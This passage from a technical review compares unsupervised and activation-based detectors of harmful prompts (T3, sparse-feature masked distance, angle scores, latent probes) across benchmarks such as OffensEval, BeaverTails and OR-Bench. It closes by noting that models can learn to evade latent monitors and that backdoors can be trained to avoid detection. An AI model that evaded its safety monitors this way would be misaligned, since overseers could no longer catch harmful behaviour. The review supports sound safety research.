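Three encoders give 12 numbers per text. A Gaussian mixture or one-class SVM, fitted to these numbers for safe texts, produces the final score.

The table compares the SVM version with whichever existing safety classifier or commercial moderation service had the highest AUROC on each test. FPR95 here is the share of safe texts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful ones.

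| Harmful texts | T3: AUROC | T3: FPR95 | Best alternative | Its AUROC | Its FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2% | Perspective API | 0.92 | 52% |
| CivilComments | 0.97 | 17% | Perspective API | 0.97 | 14% |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17% | OpenAI moderation | 0.89 | 83% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% | OpenAI moderation | 0.84 | 67% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 88% | DuoGuard | 0.85 | 81% |
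| XSTest | 0.58 | 88% | DuoGuard | 0.84 | 78% |

T3 did extremely well on some collections and poorly on others. The type of text may explain part of the difference. OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the safe texts are requests to an assistant, so a detector could do well by recognising social media posts, whether or not they are offensive. BeaverTails consists of requests, like the safe texts, and T3 did much worse on it. Testing T3 on harmless social media posts would be a useful control.

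Another test provides better evidence that T3 can detect harm. Ganguly and colleagues used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts that an assistant should refuse and safe prompts that sound risky. With the safe prompts as its reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.93, the same as DuoGuard. T3 also reached 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as study questions.

In the hardest test, the normal texts were responses that people had preferred and the anomalies were responses they had rejected. Every method scored close to 0.5. The two groups were very similar, and even the preferred responses contained a lot of profanity, so the reference set was not clean.

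One reason for caution about T3's best results is that the ball around a new text depends on which other texts are tested with it. If a batch contains many similar harmful texts, each one's ball is small and unlikely to contain a safe reference text. A single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic could have a much larger ball. In four tests, removing the two numbers that use this ball raised FPR95 from under 2% to between 21% and 35%.

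Second, some of the comparisons used weak versions of anomaly detectors. Ganguly and colleagues report that traditional methods "fail catastrophically", including the relative Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.65 on OffensEval. But they computed its reference statistics from a random subset of the safe texts and its background statistics from all of them. The score is the difference between the distances to these two sets, which should therefore nearly cancel. In a separate comparison of safe and toxic texts, their plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.94.

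### Sparse features of the assistant's own activations

The masked distance of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, does use the assistant's own activations, taken at the last token of its response. It relies on local sparsity, meaning that similar texts activate largely the same small set of sparse autoencoder features. On LLaMA3-8B, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in a typical cluster of similar texts, compared with 72 for safe text as a whole.

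The results support using few features more strongly than choosing them separately for each cluster. A single mask for all clusters gave an average AUROC of 0.904 on the five larger models. Choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster lowered the average to 0.790, while learning both a mask and small adjustments to the autoencoder for each cluster gave 0.909. Plain Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well, so the gain from sparse features was small. The mask raised AUROC substantially only on the two largest models, from 0.78 to 0.90 on GPT-oss-20B and from 0.77 to 0.86 on Gemma 4 26B.

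A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe text did much better than the masked distance, with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99 on the five larger models. The gap was wider at a usable threshold with a 5% false positive rate, where the probe caught 91% to 96% of the unsafe texts and the masked distance caught 26% to 68%. This test favours the probe because its training data included the same kinds of unsafe text. Recall can fall far on new kinds of unsafe text, as it did for MOOD's classifiers.

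Chen and colleagues reduced the high false alarm rates on harmless text from new sources, described earlier, to at most 4.1% by adjusting the score $s(x)$ separately in each cluster $c$:

$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c$$

They fitted $a_c$ and $b_c$ to a small labelled sample of safe, unsafe and unfamiliar harmless texts. The adjustment works because unsafe texts and unfamiliar harmless ones tend to fall in different clusters. On every model, half of the unsafe texts fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless texts fell in one to three other clusters. When the test included the unfamiliar harmless texts, the adjustment raised the AUROC of the masked distance from 0.27–0.75 to 0.96–0.99.

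The sample contained only 1% of the available unsafe texts, but that was still about 3,100 examples. With roughly ten unsafe examples, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89. The adjusted detector no longer learns from safe text alone, and its labelled harmless texts came from the same two sources as the harmless texts in the test. Harmless texts from a third source could cause the same false alarms again. Chen and colleagues advise against using unsupervised methods as standalone replacements for supervised safety systems.

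### Harm, refusal or wording?

A detector that reads the assistant's activations might respond only to the assistant's tendency to refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, tested this with a very simple score. It uses 200 safe prompts to find the direction $c$ in which their activations vary most, and then measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's last-token vector $z$:

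$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{z \cdot c}{\|z\|}\right)$$

Here $c$ has length 1. Angles far from the average for safe prompts, in either direction, count as anomalous.

Removing a small Qwen model's ability to refuse barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.952 afterwards and 0.950 before. The score must therefore measure something other than refusal, though that may not be harm. The harmful prompts all had nearly the same angle, with a standard deviation about a tenth of that for safe prompts, perhaps because their wording was similar. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer using the harmful test prompts, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

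Rewording the prompts separates harm from wording more directly. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rewrote harmful and harmless requests with different wording, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style additions. They tested 38 ways of reading harm from activations on 15 models, and detection got worse on the rewritten requests. Probes on the models' activations did about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples. Latent Guard, a published activation method, did worse than a word-frequency classifier on every model.

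These probes used labelled examples, so the result does not directly measure how well anomaly detectors work. It does show that the assistant's activations may add little to what another model can detect by reading the text. Future tests of anomaly detectors should therefore include a separate encoder as a baseline, using the same reference set and scoring rule.

All of these tests also use models that have not adapted to the detector. A model optimised against an activation-based detector can produce activations that the detector scores as normal. Backdoors trained to avoid detection are one example, and *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) also demonstrates this limit.
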